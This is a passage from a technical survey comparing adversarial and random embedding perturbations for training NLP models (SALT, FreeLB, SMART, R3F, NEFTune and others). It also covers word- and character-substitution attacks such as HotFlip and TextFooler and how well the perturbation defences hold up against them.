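3. Compute the penalty at the final r, and differentiate it with respect to the weights both directly and through the recorded steps.
4. Add the gradient of the ordinary loss and update the weights.

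The derivatives of the steps involve the Hessian only through its product with a vector, which finite differences can approximate with two backpropagations. Zuo and colleagues describe the extra computation as insignificant, but that seems optimistic because the method otherwise uses only a few backpropagations.

This departs from earlier practice, since Miyato and colleagues had found in 2015 that VAT worked better without this term. Unrolling has also had mixed results in generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other. Zuo and colleagues explain that unrolling in those networks requires differentiating through updates to a whole network, whereas SALT's updates involve only the embeddings of one text. This doesn't explain the 2015 result, because VAT's perturbation was also only as large as the input.

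SALT did better than all the other methods on four translation datasets. Zuo and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, perturbing the embeddings of both the source and target sentences. The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over three runs for the three smaller datasets.

| Training | English–Vietnamese | German–English | French–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
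| Adversarial training | 31.0 | 34.8 | 38.8 | not listed |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 29.0 |
| SMART | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| SALT | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 29.6 |

SALT beats SMART by 0.8 to 1.3 points on the smaller datasets (133,000 to 224,000 sentence pairs) and by 0.5 on English–German (4.5 million). The paper doesn't report the spread of scores, but the lead is consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. SALT also worked over a wide range of perturbation budgets, while SMART's scores fell steadily as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.5. This fits the group's view that ordinary perturbations are sometimes too strong and keep the model from fitting clean text.

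On the GLUE development sets, SALT raised BERT-base's average score from 81.5 to 84.5. SMART raised it to 83.8, and ordinary BERT-large, which has three times as many weights, scored 84.0. These figures are less reliable than the translation scores because they use the best result on each dataset, and because the SMART scores come from its own paper, which used a different budget and number of steps. On the test sets, SALT raised the average from 80.0 to 82.0, compared with 81.2 for FreeLB.

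### Smaller gains on the test sets

The development scores exaggerate the differences between methods. The table compares development scores with official test scores for BERT-base on two small tasks. Jiang and colleagues published no test scores for this model.

| Training | RTE, development | RTE, test | CoLA, development | CoLA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5 | 66.4 | 54.7 | 52.1 |
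| FreeLB | 70.0 | 70.1 | 58.9 | 54.5 |
| SMART | 71.2 | not listed | 59.1 | not listed |
| TAVAT | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 55.9 |
| SALT | 72.9 | 72.2 | 61.0 | 55.6 |

TAVAT's lead over FreeLB on RTE shrinks from 4.0 points on the development set to 0.9 on the test set, about what chance alone could produce with 3,000 test examples. All three methods with test scores still do better than ordinary fine-tuning, by 3.7 to 5.8 points on RTE and by 2.4 to 3.8 on CoLA. But ordinary BERT scored higher on the RTE test set than on the development set, which again suggests that the development baseline was poor. The papers on SMART, TAVAT and SALT list the same scores for ordinary BERT on all eight tasks, although each describes them as its own rerun, so their large development gains on RTE all depend on the same weak baseline score.

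Later work found simpler ways to improve such baselines. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) questions the common belief, which Zhu and colleagues shared, that small datasets make fine-tuning unstable. Many runs failed with only 1,000 training examples, but this was because they had fewer training steps, and training for longer removed nearly all the failures. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* reports that correcting a few poor default settings eliminated the useless runs and greatly reduced the benefit of other methods proposed for stabilising fine-tuning. Adversarial perturbations may likewise help less on RTE when the baseline is better, though weak baselines would not explain the gains on MNLI or in translation.

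Standards for testing have also risen. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) uses 20 seeds for each setting and splits the development examples in half, one half for choosing the best version of a model and the other for scoring it. None of the GLUE development results above meets that standard.

In 2025, FreeLB and TAVAT still appeared in research on fine-tuning encoders such as BERT, but as defences against attacks, which was not their main purpose. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* counts them among the methods whose repeated search for perturbations takes too much computation. Its alternative needs no perturbations. For each text, the method finds the direction in which the last layer's token vectors are largest overall, removes that component from every vector, and then fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way.

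## Is the worst-case direction needed, or would random noise do?

Adversarial methods use extra computation to find a damaging direction. A one-step adversarial update takes two backpropagations and VAT takes three, whereas training on embeddings with random noise takes one, the same as ordinary training. The search is worthwhile only if the direction it finds improves a model more than a change requiring less computation would.

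### What the geometry shows

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, repeat the usual argument for using the gradient, that random noise barely changes the loss because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Miyato and colleagues had already made this argument for film reviews.

Comparing vectors of equal length makes sense for attacks, but a regulariser can use much longer noise. With two classes, random perturbation training with this longer noise penalises the same quantity as VAT, at least to second order. Random noise therefore has to be longer, but the geometry doesn't imply that it must work less well. In the early experiments, though, VAT beat random perturbations on every image task, and noise gave only about two fifths of VAT's gain on film reviews.

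Another argument against searching for the worst-case direction is that much of the benefit may come from consistency training, which penalises a model for changing its answer when its input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. If so, many kinds of change might work about equally well. A clean test would alter only the direction. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes a control of this kind for attacks on the language model GPT-2. The control puts a random token in each position where a gradient-guided attack replaces one. Comparisons of training methods, however, usually change several things at once.

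### Random words in translation

Takase and Kiyono compared methods by training time as well as score. They trained translation models on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, using either Sato and colleagues' VAT perturbations or changes to the words that take less computation. Random replacement swaps a word for any other in the vocabulary, and similar-word replacement favours words with similar embeddings. Word dropout sets a word's embedding to zero. Each of these methods changes up to about one word in ten. Scheduled sampling, an older method, replaces some of the decoder's input words with the model's own predictions.

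The table gives average BLEU scores over seven test sets. Speeds are relative to the standard Transformer without perturbations.

| Training | Standard model, BLEU | Speed | Larger model, BLEU | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 26.59 | 1.00 | 26.88 | 0.60 |
| Random replacement | 26.61 | 0.99 | 27.57 | 0.60 |
| Similar-word replacement | 26.66 | 0.95 | 27.37 | 0.55 |
| Word dropout | 26.67 | 1.00 | 27.52 | 0.60 |
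| Scheduled sampling | 26.54 | 0.88 | 26.99 | 0.52 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 26.72 | 0.44 | 27.34 | 0.20 |

For the standard model, the differences in score are too small to matter. The larger model benefited more, and random replacement scored 0.23 points higher than adversarial perturbations while training three times as fast. Nearly all of that lead comes from two of the seven test sets. On the other five, the two methods are within 0.1 points of each other, so it is safer to call them equally good.

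Takase and Kiyono estimate that one adversarial training run of the larger model costs about 1,800 dollars on rented cloud machines. Random replacement is three times as fast, so a run would cost about 600 dollars. Anyone who needs several runs to tune the settings would save the difference on each one.

Takase and Kiyono trained every model for the same number of updates but tuned the methods unequally. They copied the adversarial settings from Sato and colleagues, who had worked with much smaller datasets. For the methods that needed less compute, they tried changing the encoder's words, the decoder's words or both, and used the test sets themselves to choose between these options. The choice made a difference for the larger model, where random replacement scored 26.89 when applied only to the decoder's words and 27.57 when applied to both.

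Another experiment, with 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and three runs per method, compares the methods at nearly equal training time. After the same number of updates, adversarial perturbations scored 36.09 and word dropout 35.64. Takase and Kiyono then doubled the number of updates for the faster methods, so that they took about as long as adversarial training. Word dropout reached 36.06, and its combination with similar-word replacement reached 36.22. They did not train the unperturbed model for longer, so some of this improvement may come from the extra training rather than the perturbations. But the adversarial search had no clear advantage when training time was about equal.

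Adversarial training also failed on two summarisation datasets. Its loss exploded with every random seed the researchers tried, and they lacked the resources to search for better settings. The word-based methods trained normally on both datasets.

Adversarial training also did not help much with faulty input. When Takase and Kiyono replaced one source word in ten with a random word, the larger model scored 17.80 after ordinary training and 18.08 after adversarial training. It scored 18.93 after training with random word replacement and 23.13 after training with replacement by similar words.

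These experiments show that translation models can get about the same benefit without a gradient search. They don't isolate the effect of the perturbation's direction, because none of the methods that skip this search adds a random vector to the embeddings.

### Rewriting the text

*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* also applies its method, UDA, to text. UDA translates an unlabelled review into French and back into English, choosing words partly at random to vary the wording. Its consistency penalty works like VAT's.

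With only 20 labelled IMDB reviews, UDA had an error rate of 4.20%. The best earlier result listed in the paper was 4.32%, from an LSTM trained with VAT and other losses on all 25,000 labelled reviews. This is weak evidence that back-translation works better than VAT, because the UDA model started from BERT-large further pretrained on film reviews. The table shows how much the starting point mattered.

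| Starting point | IMDB error, 20 labels | With UDA |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43.27% | 25.23% |
| BERT-base | 18.40% | 5.45% |
| BERT-large | 11.72% | 4.78% |
| BERT-large, further pretrained on reviews | 6.50% | 4.20% |

UDA helped in every case, but without pretraining it fell far short of the LSTM's result. The paper doesn't include a fair comparison, which would apply VAT's perturbations to the same BERT model with the same labels and a similar amount of tuning.

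Even good paraphrases may not be essential. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings and 2,500 labels, UDA with back-translation lowered the error from 50.80% to 41.35%. Random word replacement lowered it to 43.38%, which is nearly four fifths of the same improvement. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports that random replacement did at least as well as back-translation on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. On a task with scientific text, back-translation left the model 7.5 F1 points worse than training on the labels alone, probably because the translation models had not been trained on scientific writing.

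The same paper tested the consistency penalty on labelled texts alone. In most of the experiments, this improved on ordinary training, with between 20% and 48% of the gain achieved when all the unlabelled texts were used as well. The penalty can therefore help without extra data or a search for the worst change. This result is relevant to SMART and similar fine-tuning methods, which also apply their penalty only to labelled examples.

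### SMART without the search

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) keeps SMART's consistency penalty but removes the search for the worst perturbation. Its method, R3F, adds normal or uniform random noise to the embeddings instead.

By the R3F paper's count, an R3F update takes as much computation as four forward passes, compared with three for ordinary fine-tuning and at least six for SMART or FreeLB. This count is probably too low for both R3F and SMART, because the weight update normally requires backpropagating through both the clean and the perturbed computation. By the count used above for VAT, R3F needs two backpropagations and one-step SMART needs three. By either count, removing a single search step saves about a third of the computation.

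R3F was tested against a stronger baseline than the earlier methods were. Aghajanyan and colleagues adopted longer training and a corrected optimiser, as *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* recommends. With RoBERTa-large, these changes raised the median CoLA score over ten runs from 66.2 to 68.4, and R3F raised it further to 70.6. On SST-2, however, R3F's median was below the improved baseline's 96.9.

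The comparison with adversarial methods is less even. Aghajanyan and colleagues gave every method they ran the same tuning budget, and R3F had a higher median and a higher maximum than SMART on the three tasks where they plotted both. But their main table compares R3F's best run out of ten with scores from the FreeLB and SMART papers. On CoLA, R3F scored 71.2 and FreeLB 71.1, but FreeLB's score is a median over five runs, and R3F's own median is half a point lower. On RTE, R3F's best run scored 88.5, while Jiang and colleagues reported 92.0 for SMART.

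Other researchers still treated the question as settled. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) uses R3F as a baseline but omits FreeLB and SMART, on the grounds that R3F had outperformed them.

The noise itself also seems unlikely to have produced R3F's gains. Its scale was 0.00001 per entry, so a vector of normally distributed noise for a 128-token input would have a length of about 0.0036, the same as SMART's largest possible perturbation. Under the second-order approximation, such noise would cause an average KL divergence of just 0.001 only if the Hessian's eigenvalues added up to 20 million.

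Dropout may be a better explanation. The models used a dropout rate of 0.1, and if the clean and noisy passes switched off different parts of the network, dropout would change the outputs much more than the noise would. R3F would then work mainly like the Π-model, by training a network to give similar outputs under different dropout. A run with the penalty but without the noise would test this, but Aghajanyan and colleagues don't report one. The same doubt applies to SMART, since its perturbations were just as small.

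### Noise in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning teaches a language model to answer requests by fine-tuning it on example requests and answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings during this training, with no consistency penalty and no extra pass through the network. For a text of L tokens with d numbers per embedding, they drew each entry of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by

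α/√(Ld).

In NEFTune, the whole noise vector typically has a length of α/√3, whatever the length of the text. NEFTune tests α = 5, 10 and 15, giving lengths of about 2.9, 5.8 and 8.7, whereas FreeLB limited its perturbations on RTE to a length of 0.15. The comparison is rough because the models and their embeddings differ, but NEFTune does use the freedom to make random noise long.

The main test was AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. The score is the percentage of a model's answers that another language model prefers to those of an older OpenAI model. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B scored 29.79%, and NEFTune raised this to 64.69%. The average score across four training datasets rose from 57.71% to 72.80%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

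NEFTune also made the answers much longer, and judges tend to prefer long answers. Average length after training on Alpaca rose from 375 to 1,062 characters. Jain and colleagues tested whether length explained the higher scores, using an Alpaca model that scored 32.36% without noise and 61.99% with it. Asking the model trained without noise for a long and comprehensive answer raised its score to 48.01%, about half of NEFTune's gain, although its answers were still shorter than NEFTune's. Forcing it to write as much as the NEFTune model gave only 38.58%, so length alone doesn't seem to account for the whole gain.

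Some evidence does not rely on the AI judge. The NEFTune model had a higher loss on its training data but a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, as expected from a regulariser. In a small human study, annotators preferred NEFTune's answer in 88 of 140 cases and the ordinary model's in 30, with 22 draws. The annotators had co-written the paper, though they saw the answers in random order. Excluding draws, NEFTune won 74.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% when GPT-4 judged the same pairs of models.

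Jain and colleagues also compared NEFTune with FreeLB, using LLaMA-1-7B and another instruction dataset. The ordinary model scored 62.30%, FreeLB 63.48% and NEFTune 67.45%. NEFTune's lead over FreeLB is about 32 of the 805 instructions. This is the closest of these comparisons to a test of random against adversarial embedding noise, and random noise scored higher with less computation. But the tuning is hard to compare, because they chose NEFTune's noise level by its AlpacaEval score and don't report how thoroughly they tuned FreeLB.

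Later results with NEFTune were mixed. *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024) reports that human judges preferred the NEFTune version of a 7-billion-weight chat model 55% of the time when training data was limited, but only 48% of the time when all four million training examples were used. This fits the usual pattern for regularisers, which usually help most when data is scarce.

*Retro-li* (2024) tested similar noise in a small language model that retrieves related passages while predicting text. Adding noise to the input, the retrieved passages or both did not improve average perplexity on Wikipedia text across three random seeds. Because this task differs from instruction tuning, the finding limits how widely the method applies more than it contradicts the original result.

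### Newer comparisons on small datasets

In the most extensive recent comparison, gradient-based perturbations worked better than random noise for classification. Cohen and colleagues used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. LoRA, for example, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Their adversarial method takes one FGSM step on the embeddings, changing each entry by at most 0.0001, and trains on the perturbed embeddings.

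On Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, the method raised the accuracy of BERT-base with LoRA from 66.42% to 72.86% when trained on about 1,000 examples, but only from 91.56% to 91.77% when trained on the full set. The method also did better than NEFTune on questions with deleted, swapped or replaced words.

Results were closer on a task about relations between pairs of words, where accuracy on clean data was 89.83% with adversarial training, 89.08% with NEFTune and 89.81% with neither. When Cohen and colleagues deleted a character from each test input, accuracy was 61.19% with NEFTune and 60.84% with adversarial training, a difference well within the spread between runs.

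An adversarial step took 1.27 to 1.40 times as long as ordinary training, less than the doubling one would expect from the number of passes. Tuning added more computation, since Cohen and colleagues tried 21 combinations of norm and budget on Banking77. The best combination scored 72.86%, and they report that same score as their result. A budget ten times smaller gave 67.43%, and one ten times larger gave 63.03%, which is worse than no perturbation. They describe no comparable search for NEFTune, so its disadvantage may partly reflect poorer tuning.

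With DeBERTa-v3 and little data, adversarial training added 23.6 points to clean accuracy with LoRA but only 1.3 points when all the weights were trainable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that having fewer trainable weights makes the perturbations more effective. A gain this large could also mean that the baseline, ordinary LoRA, had not trained for long enough.

On tasks where the model writes an answer, neither type of noise was consistently better. The table shows results after training on 200 examples. TweetQA is a dataset of questions about tweets, and exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

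| Task and model | Ordinary | NEFTune | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, LLaMA-3.2-1B (exact match) | 58.92 | 59.72 | 57.00 | 52.64 |
| SQuAD, Qwen-2.5-7B (exact match) | 58.00 | 58.12 | 53.92 | not listed |
| TweetQA, LLaMA-3.2-1B (F1) | 65.5 | 66.9 | not listed | 66.6 |
| TweetQA, LLaMA-2-7B (F1) | 68.09 | 69.34 | 76.57 | 66.71 |

NEFTune never did worse than ordinary training, but its gains were at most 1.4 points, no more than the typical spread between runs. FreeLB lowered both SQuAD scores but beat NEFTune by more than seven points on TweetQA with LLaMA-2-7B. Such a large reversal suggests that the best choice depends on the task and the settings.

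Cohen and colleagues found their own embedding perturbations less effective on these tasks, so they had GPT-5.2 write several versions of each training example, including paraphrases and typing errors, and trained on the version with the highest loss. This gave the best clean score in all four rows of the table, including 72.84 on SQuAD with Qwen. But they didn't test training on a randomly chosen version, so the gain could come from the variety of the rewritten text rather than from choosing the hardest version.

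## Do perturbed embeddings correspond to words, and does training on them stop real attacks?

A perturbed embedding rarely corresponds to a new word. It stays closest to the word it came from as long as it moves less than half the distance to that word's nearest neighbour. In the film-review classifier of Miyato and colleagues, "great" was roughly 9 from its nearest neighbour, while a perturbation with a size limit of 5 moved a typical word by about 0.3. Attackers can submit only real text, so they have to use the gradient to choose words. Whether training on perturbed embeddings stops them depends on how the model behaves when an embedding moves the much larger distance from one word to another.

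### From a gradient to a replacement word

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a small LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For a chosen word, they computed whether raising each entry of its embedding would make the classifier's answer more or less likely. They then searched a vocabulary of 10,000 words for the one whose difference from the original embedding best matched, in sign, the changes that would make that answer less likely. Like FGSM, this method uses only the signs of the gradient, but it chooses among existing word vectors.

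Changing an average of 9.18 words per review, in reviews of about 71 words, made the classifier wrong on all 2,000 reviews. The classifier had been trained on these reviews and had classified them all correctly before the changes, but its accuracy on test reviews was only 78.21%. The search did not require replacements to preserve meaning, so some may have changed what the review said. In those cases, the classifier's new answer was not necessarily a mistake.

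Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the size of the gradient as well as its signs. Replacing one word with another changes the embedding by e_new − e_old, so the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by

(e_new − e_old) · g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the old word's embedding. (They write the score for one-hot vectors, which gives the same number.) A single backward pass supplies g for every position in the text, and the rest is dot products. A 239-word review and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow about 2.4 million single-word replacements. Testing them all directly would take a separate run of the network for each.

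### The nearest word and the most damaging word

Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 0), the gradient there is (0.6, 0.8), and ε is 0.5. The gradient has length 1, so the fast gradient method moves the embedding by (0.3, 0.4). The vocabulary has two other words, A at (1.2, 0.2) and B at (0, 2).

| Point | Change from the original | Length of the change | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
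| Perturbed embedding (1.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word A (1.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Word B (0, 2) | (−1, 2) | 2.24 | 1.00 |

Word A is the closest to the perturbed embedding, at a distance of 0.22, but it would raise the loss by little more than half as much. B has the highest HotFlip score, but its distance from the original word is more than four times the budget. Matching signs selects A, because both entries of its change have the same sign as the gradient, while the first entry of B's change does not.

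B's score is less reliable because it depends on the loss staying linear over a long distance. B might also mean something quite different from the original word. But an attacker doesn't have to stay within a budget of 0.5, and training within that radius doesn't guarantee how the model behaves at B.

### How much depends on preserving the meaning

Ebrahimi and colleagues applied their score mainly to characters, since people can usually still read a misspelt word. They attacked a network that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four categories, and they allowed a change only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary. By changing at most 10% of the characters, they made the network misclassify more than 90% of the texts with at least 90% confidence. The median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% on clean texts to 85.71% on altered ones.

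Whole words were harder to attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech, and they left common function words unchanged. Under these rules, they found adversarial examples with one or two changed words for only 41 test sentences, or 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly. Papernot and colleagues reached a 100% error rate, but the classifiers and the number of changes also differed, so the results are not a fair comparison of the two scores. The contrast still suggests that strict rules about meaning remove most of the apparent threat from gradient-chosen words. *OutFlip* (2021) later used the word-level score, with the same two similarity rules, to generate sentences outside the topics a classifier was trained on.

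### Perturbing towards real words

Another way to connect perturbations with words is to limit the directions in which an embedding can move. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, whose lead author Motoki Sato also led the 2019 translation study, lets each word move only along the directions to its ten nearest words. If dₖ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the word to neighbour k, the perturbation is

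r = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₁₀d₁₀.

One gradient step sets the weights αₖ, subject to a single limit on the Euclidean norm of all the weights in the text. The gradient with respect to αₖ is dₖ · g, so a neighbour's weight depends on how well its direction matches the gradient, not on how far away it is.

If A and B are the only neighbours in the example above, these dot products are 0.99 and 0.45. A budget of 0.5 gives weights of 0.46 and 0.21, and the word moves to (1.23, 0.51). This point is not a word either, but people can interpret the perturbation because the largest weight identifies a replacement word, here A.

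Sato and his co-authors expected this restriction to reduce accuracy, since it leaves each word at most ten directions out of 256. They reran the film-review experiments and others with both versions, using the same network. The table gives the test errors.

| Collection | Baseline | Adversarial | Adversarial, towards words | VAT | VAT, towards words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% | 5.69% | 5.66% |
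| Elec | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% | 5.66% | 5.18% |
| RCV1 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% | 11.80% | 11.68% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% | 14.26% | 14.12% |

The restricted perturbations did at least as well in all eight comparisons. On IMDB the differences are ten reviews or fewer out of 25,000, but on Elec they are 90 and 120, which is more convincing. The RCV1 baseline was weak because the group lacked the resources to pretrain a large language model on the news stories. On DBpedia the restriction raised the error by 0.07 points with adversarial training and by 0.02 with VAT.

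The other task was to mark the ungrammatical words in essays by learners of English. The restriction changed the score, which weights precision above recall, by less than 0.1 points with either method. With or without the restriction, both methods scored at least 2.6 points above the baseline's 39.21.

These reruns also cast doubt on VAT's one failure in 2016, when it raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes by 1.2 points. In Sato's rerun it lowered the error by 3.1 points, so short texts and a huge amount of unlabelled data are not enough to make the method fail.

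A control on IMDB moved each word's embedding towards randomly chosen neighbours. With only the labelled reviews, the error rate was 6.69%, hardly better than the 6.74% from random noise. With the unlabelled reviews included, it was 6.08%, against 6.44% for random noise. Directions towards real words seem to help somewhat even without a gradient, although using the gradient to weight them helped more.

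The restricted perturbations were also easier to interpret. In a positive review, the largest one pointed from "better" to "worse". The ordinary perturbation in the same review came closest to pointing from the end-of-text marker to "Analyze", but it barely matched the direction of any word. Replacing "better" with "worse" reverses the meaning, however, so the resulting text would not be an adversarial example. In a more useful case, changing "this" to "that" in a negative review made the classifier call it positive. The paper presents such texts as illustrations and does not measure accuracy under attack.

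### An early test against real edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared training on perturbed embeddings with training on real edits. To perturb embeddings, they adapted the method of Miyato and colleagues to character embeddings. To make real edits, they changed a fifth of the characters in each training text, choosing the changes either at random or with HotFlip's score. They then attacked each network with a stronger version of HotFlip that searched several combinations of changes.

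| Training | Error on clean texts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Character changes chosen by gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Assuming that the attacks counted here were only on texts the network had first classified correctly, accuracy under attack was about 2% after ordinary training, 12% after training on perturbed embeddings and 28% after training on gradient-chosen edits. Training on perturbed embeddings therefore gave some protection against real edits, and more than training on random edits did. Training on gradient-chosen edits worked better still, but it had the advantage of using the same kind of edit as the attack.

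### A benchmark of word-substitution attacks

Most later tests use attacks such as TextFooler, which need no gradients. These attacks use the classifier's outputs to find the words that most affect its answer, then replace them with similar words until the answer changes. Researchers had tested defences against versions of these attacks that used different synonym lists and limits on how many words could change. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) put ten existing defences through the same tests.

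They limited the attacks to keep the altered texts reasonable. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news story (AG News, averaging 44 words) or 10% in a film review (IMDB, averaging 208). It could consider at most 50 replacements per word, and a separate model had to judge the new text similar to the original. No defence could use the attacker's list of synonyms. The table shows accuracy on clean texts and on 1,000 attacked texts from each collection. BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest replacements.

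| Training of BERT | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
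| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

With 1,000 texts, a difference of less than about four points between two methods could be due to chance, but most gains over ordinary training are much larger. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, which all perturb embeddings, raised accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy. Earlier research had applied such training to text mainly to improve results on clean data. But the protection was still poor. After FreeLB training, TextFooler reduced accuracy on film reviews from 93.0% to 29.4%.

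Adding adversarial texts to the training data worked better than FreeLB against TextFooler on the news stories, but clearly worse on the film reviews. Longer texts allow many more combinations of word replacements, and a fixed set of training examples covers only a few of them. This defence also requires the developer to know which attack to expect.

### Larger budgets

Li and colleagues made FreeLB++ by removing FreeLB's limit on the perturbation's length. The perturbation then grows by at most one step length at each step, so the number of steps determines how long it can get. They used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB, whereas the original FreeLB experiments used two or three. A 30-step update takes about 30 times as many backward passes as an ordinary fine-tuning update.

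They also varied the budget directly on AG News. A budget of 1 gave the same results as no limit, because the steps never took the perturbation that far.

| Budget | PGD: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | FreeLB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 or no limit | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

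Larger budgets more than doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler and raised FreeLB's by half. One would expect this if small perturbations never reach the neighbouring words.

Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked later, at ten steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB, and fell with further steps. Li and colleagues suggest that very large perturbations produce inputs too unlike the original text for the model to learn anything useful.

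Larger budgets did not help FreeLB against BERT-Attack on the news stories, where FreeLB++ scored 41.8% and ordinary FreeLB 43.9%, but on the film reviews the gain against the same attack was 18 points. The comparison may overstate the advantage of FreeLB++, because Li and colleagues studied how its settings affected accuracy under attack but generally took the other methods' settings from the original papers. But PGD improved in much the same way, so the effect of the budget is not limited to one algorithm.

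### Training on the space between synonyms

A Euclidean budget allows movement in every direction, towards antonyms as easily as towards synonyms. DNE, from 2020, and ASCC, from 2021, use a list of synonyms to define the allowed region. For each word, the region is the convex hull of its embedding e₀ and the embeddings of its synonyms e₁ to eₘ, which contains every weighted average

e = λ₀e₀ + λ₁e₁ + … + λₘeₘ,

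with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The hull includes every listed synonym, however far away it is. If the loss is linear, its maximum over the hull always occurs at a corner, which is a real word. In the example with words A and B, suppose that only A is a synonym of the original word. The hull is then the line from the original word to A, and the worst point on it is A itself. The more damaging word B lies outside.

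This approach also handles combinations of replacements. A sentence of 20 words with four synonyms each has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible versions. That is too many to train on separately, but the hulls contain them all.

However, the defence depends on its list. In the benchmark, where the attacker had a different list, ASCC and DNE did no better than FreeLB against TextFooler, and both lowered clean accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave both defences the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler on the news stories rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE. A real defender would not normally have that list, and both scores are still below the 51.5% of FreeLB++, which uses no list.

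About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. Such a large overlap gives less protection than it might seem to, because an attacker needs only a few damaging replacements that the defender's list leaves out.

### When a defence hides its weakness

A defence can raise accuracy under attack without making the model more stable. Some defences make many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the model's answers. When Li and colleagues tested one of these, SAFER, against TextFooler on the news stories, its accuracy was 31.8% when they averaged the model's outputs and 78.6% when they took a majority vote.

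They attribute most of this jump to how TextFooler works. It keeps a replacement that even slightly lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. A vote is often nearly unanimous until the answer flips, so it hides these small changes and leaves the attack with little to guide it. An attack designed for voting systems might find the same weak points. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the outputs when testing such defences, as they did for the main results.

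### Removing a component instead of adding perturbations

In 2025, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* compared the main embedding methods with its own defence, PuRe, which removes the largest shared component from a text's token vectors. The experiments used the full test sets of six datasets, including film reviews (SST-2), pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases (MRPC) and pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other (SICK). The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, along with averages over all six datasets.

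| Training of BERT | SST-2 | MRPC | SICK | Average under TextFooler | Average on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 2.3% | 20.8% | 10.7% | 89.8% |
| PGD | 12.6% | 9.9% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 89.3% |
| FreeLB | 10.8% | 11.5% | 28.1% | 19.0% | 90.5% |
| TAVAT | 12.2% | 8.7% | 35.5% | 22.3% | 89.3% |
| DNE | 10.9% | 22.0% | 29.5% | 21.6% | 84.8% |
| PuRe | 30.4% | 17.2% | 38.7% | 36.2% | 88.1% |

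Perturbing embeddings again roughly doubled accuracy under attack, from a very low starting point. PuRe had the highest accuracy in 15 of 18 comparisons (three attacks on each of the six datasets). It lost 1.7 points on clean text and needs no search for perturbations. The scores are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because the attacks ran with default settings instead of the benchmark's limits. The comparison also leaves out FreeLB++, so it shows only that PuRe does better than embedding perturbations with the usual small budgets.

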